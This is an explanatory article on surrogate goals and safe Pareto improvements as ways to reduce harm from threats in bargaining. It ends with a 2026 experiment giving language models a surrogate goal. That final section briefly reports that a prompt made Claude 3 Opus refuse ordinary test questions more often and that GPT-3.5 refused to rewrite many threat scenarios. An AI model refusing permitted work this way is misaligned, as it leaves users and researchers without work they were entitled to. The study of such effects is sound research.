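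Once Bob cares about spheres, he has a reason to protect himself from threats to create them. He might delete the new goal, or adopt a second surrogate goal to protect the first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who independently proposed a similar idea, saw this instability as a fatal flaw. Baumann replies that Bob could commit himself not to change his values again. An agent that follows updateless decision theory could avoid the problem by keeping its original values and treating threats about spheres as serious, if that is the best policy.

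Baumann doubts that people can change their goals this way, though he wonders whether strong reactions to the burning of flags or holy books work a little like surrogate goals. He thinks the idea is more realistic for advanced AI systems, whose developers could include a surrogate goal from the start.

### When the threatener would switch

Alice will threaten the sphere only if doing so is no worse for her than threatening the animals. Suppose she gains 20 when Bob pays and loses 5 when she carries out a threat. If he gives in to threats against the animals half the time, each is worth 7.5 to her on average. If he gave in to threats against the sphere only 45% of the time, each would be worth 6.25, so she would go on threatening the animals. Bob therefore has to take the surrogate goal seriously, even though a threat carried out against the sphere would do no harm by his old values.

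He could give her a small incentive to switch. If making the sphere cost her 4.9 and he still gave in half the time, threatening to make it would be worth 7.55 to her. The small saving can compensate her for the risk that he isn't as worried about spheres as he appears. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls a target's policy "concession-equivalent" if the target is as likely to give in to the harmless threat as to an equally credible threat against its original goal that would cost the threatener slightly more to carry out.

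Baumann wants surrogate goals to change the threatener's prospects as little as possible. A goal that made extortion more profitable would attract more threats, while one that made it less profitable might lead threateners to punish people for adopting it, and they would aim that punishment at the original goal. The balance is hard to maintain. For example, advances in mining could make platinum spheres cheap. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* adds that the two sides may not know how attractive each kind of threat is to the other. A threatener who enjoys cruelty would also need a larger incentive to give it up.

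Alice also has to believe Bob. If she thinks his new goal is a ruse, she will threaten the animals, and he will be about as badly off as if he had never adopted it. Once he has adopted the goal, he has a reason to keep it secret, since telling her invites threats to make spheres. Baumann therefore thinks it is easier for Bob to announce the change before he makes it.

Many people care about animals, so a threat to mistreat them puts pressure on all of them at once. If each person adopted a different surrogate goal, a threat against any one of those goals would put pressure on only one person, and Alice might still prefer to threaten the animals. People with the same values would therefore need to choose the same surrogate goal, but Baumann sees no obvious way for them to coordinate on such an arbitrary choice.

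Surrogate goals could reduce the harm that results from refusing threats. Baumann suggests adopting one before trying measures that threateners dislike, such as a policy of never giving in, so that any punishment for those measures falls on the surrogate. If a suffering minimizer did this, a threat carried out after it refused would no longer cause the suffering it most wants to avoid.

But the order matters. If Bob already minds spheres when he sets his policy, he has something to lose by refusing, so he won't refuse recklessly. If he instead set his policy while he still cared only about animals, knowing that Alice would later threaten only spheres, he could refuse every demand without putting animals at risk. Alice would expect this and have no reason to switch to threatening spheres. So surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making other commitments about bargaining,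 and a race to commit could leave no time for that.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how parties bargain that is certain to leave none of them worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) illustrate the idea with two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each country has a commission of experts decide whether to demand the desert and send an army, or give it up and defend only the country's existing territory. If both commissions demand the desert, the countries fight a devastating war.

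The countries can instead tell their commissions not to raise armies, to make demands by sending only a leader, and to act as if two conflicting demands were as bad as war. Each country gives these instructions only if the other does the same, because otherwise one could send an army against an undefended neighbour.

| What the commissions do | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs as the commissions see them under the new instructions | Real payoffs under the new instructions |
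|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3 each | −3 each | 1 each |
| One demands it and the other gives it up | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Neither demands it | 1 each | 1 each | 1 each |

The commissions face the same choices and apparent payoffs as before, so they should make the same decisions. Whatever they decide, neither country does worse, and both do better if the commissions would otherwise have started a war. Nobody has to predict what the commissions will do or agree on a fair division of the desert. The argument assumes only that the commissions never choose an option when another would be better whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way.

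For example, suppose each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, independently of the other. They clash one time in sixteen, and replacing war with a harmless clash raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. A country that tends to back down will do so just as often, so such improvements, like surrogate goals, don't help a side that already has a weak bargaining position.

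Parties can also leave their first round of bargaining unchanged and add a fallback in case it fails. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) calls this renegotiation. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AI systems in a negotiation. One demands half of what is at stake, and the other demands 80% and would set off a doomsday device if refused. They could keep these demands but agree that, if talks fail, they will fight without the device. They could also agree to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting.

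Each party still has to want to join. The other side may demand more because failure has become less harmful, so a party may insist on evidence that its cooperation won't change the other's demands. There may also be several possible improvements, each favouring a different party, which creates a new bargaining problem.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, study how often safe Pareto improvements exist. In their scheme, the players commit in advance to actions that depend on which words they choose, and the words have no meaning of their own. The researchers generated 50,000 random two-player games for each number of options per player from three to nine. Letting players pay each other made improvements much more common than earlier methods did, and letting them destroy some of their own gains also made improvements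 more common. But payments tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to use.

They also propose selling the benefit of avoiding conflict to an outsider. In one version of Chicken, the drivers' payoffs total −18 if both refuse to swerve and 6 otherwise. The drivers could commit to an outcome worth 6 in total and divide it so that each gets what their choice of words would have earned. Whenever those words correspond to a crash, this leaves 24 over, which they could promise in advance to an outside investor. An investor who expects a payout one time in 36 would pay up to two thirds of a unit for the promise. The drivers share this money, which raises their expected total from 5⅓ to as much as 6.

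### Surrogate goals in language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tried to give language models a surrogate goal of preventing other people from burning their own money. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory or it will spend money spreading damaging rumours about him. In the surrogate version, the company instead threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat that the model should ignore, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

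The researchers compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. The second was fine-tuning, or further training, on examples in which the model responded to a threat to burn money as it would to an ordinary threat. The third used three separate requests, in which the model first judged whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and finally responded to the result. The fourth followed the same steps but used a model specially trained to do the rewriting.

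The three-step methods never show the surrogate threat to the model that decides whether to give in. If the model were shown that the threat is harmless to its user, it might be less likely to give in, and threateners would then have a reason to go back to ordinary threats.

To measure success, the researchers sampled 20 responses to each threat and estimated how much the chance of giving in to a surrogate threat differed from the original model's chance of giving in to the ordinary one. They also tested the models on 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for reasons other than a threat. A model with a well-designed surrogate goal should behave in these scenarios as it did before it had the goal.

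| Method | Match between responses to surrogate and ordinary threats | Typical change in behaviour when there is no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Much worse than the other methods | A little over 5 percentage points with written reasoning, more than 10 without |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three steps, with or without the trained rewriter | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

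Fine-tuning and the three-step methods also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged and had little or no effect on scores in tests of general ability. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some of those tests, apparently because it more often refused to answer. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step approach because it had the fewest side effects. The approach worked poorly with GPT-3.5, which refused to rewrite so many of the threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable results.

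The researchers did the fine-tuning in April 2024, and newer models might follow even the simple prompt better. The scenarios were also easy in that the model could only give in or refuse. If the model could have responded to a smear campaign with its own advertisements, it would have been unclear what the equivalent response to burning money was.

The experiment had no real threatener, so it doesn't show whether one would believe in the surrogate goal and target it instead. Some models initially seemed inclined never to give in to threats, so the researchers had to change the prompt to get more varied behaviour. A model that always refuses already treats both kinds of threat alike. When the researchers' methods work, the model is as easy to extort as before, and its user loses just as much money to successful threats.
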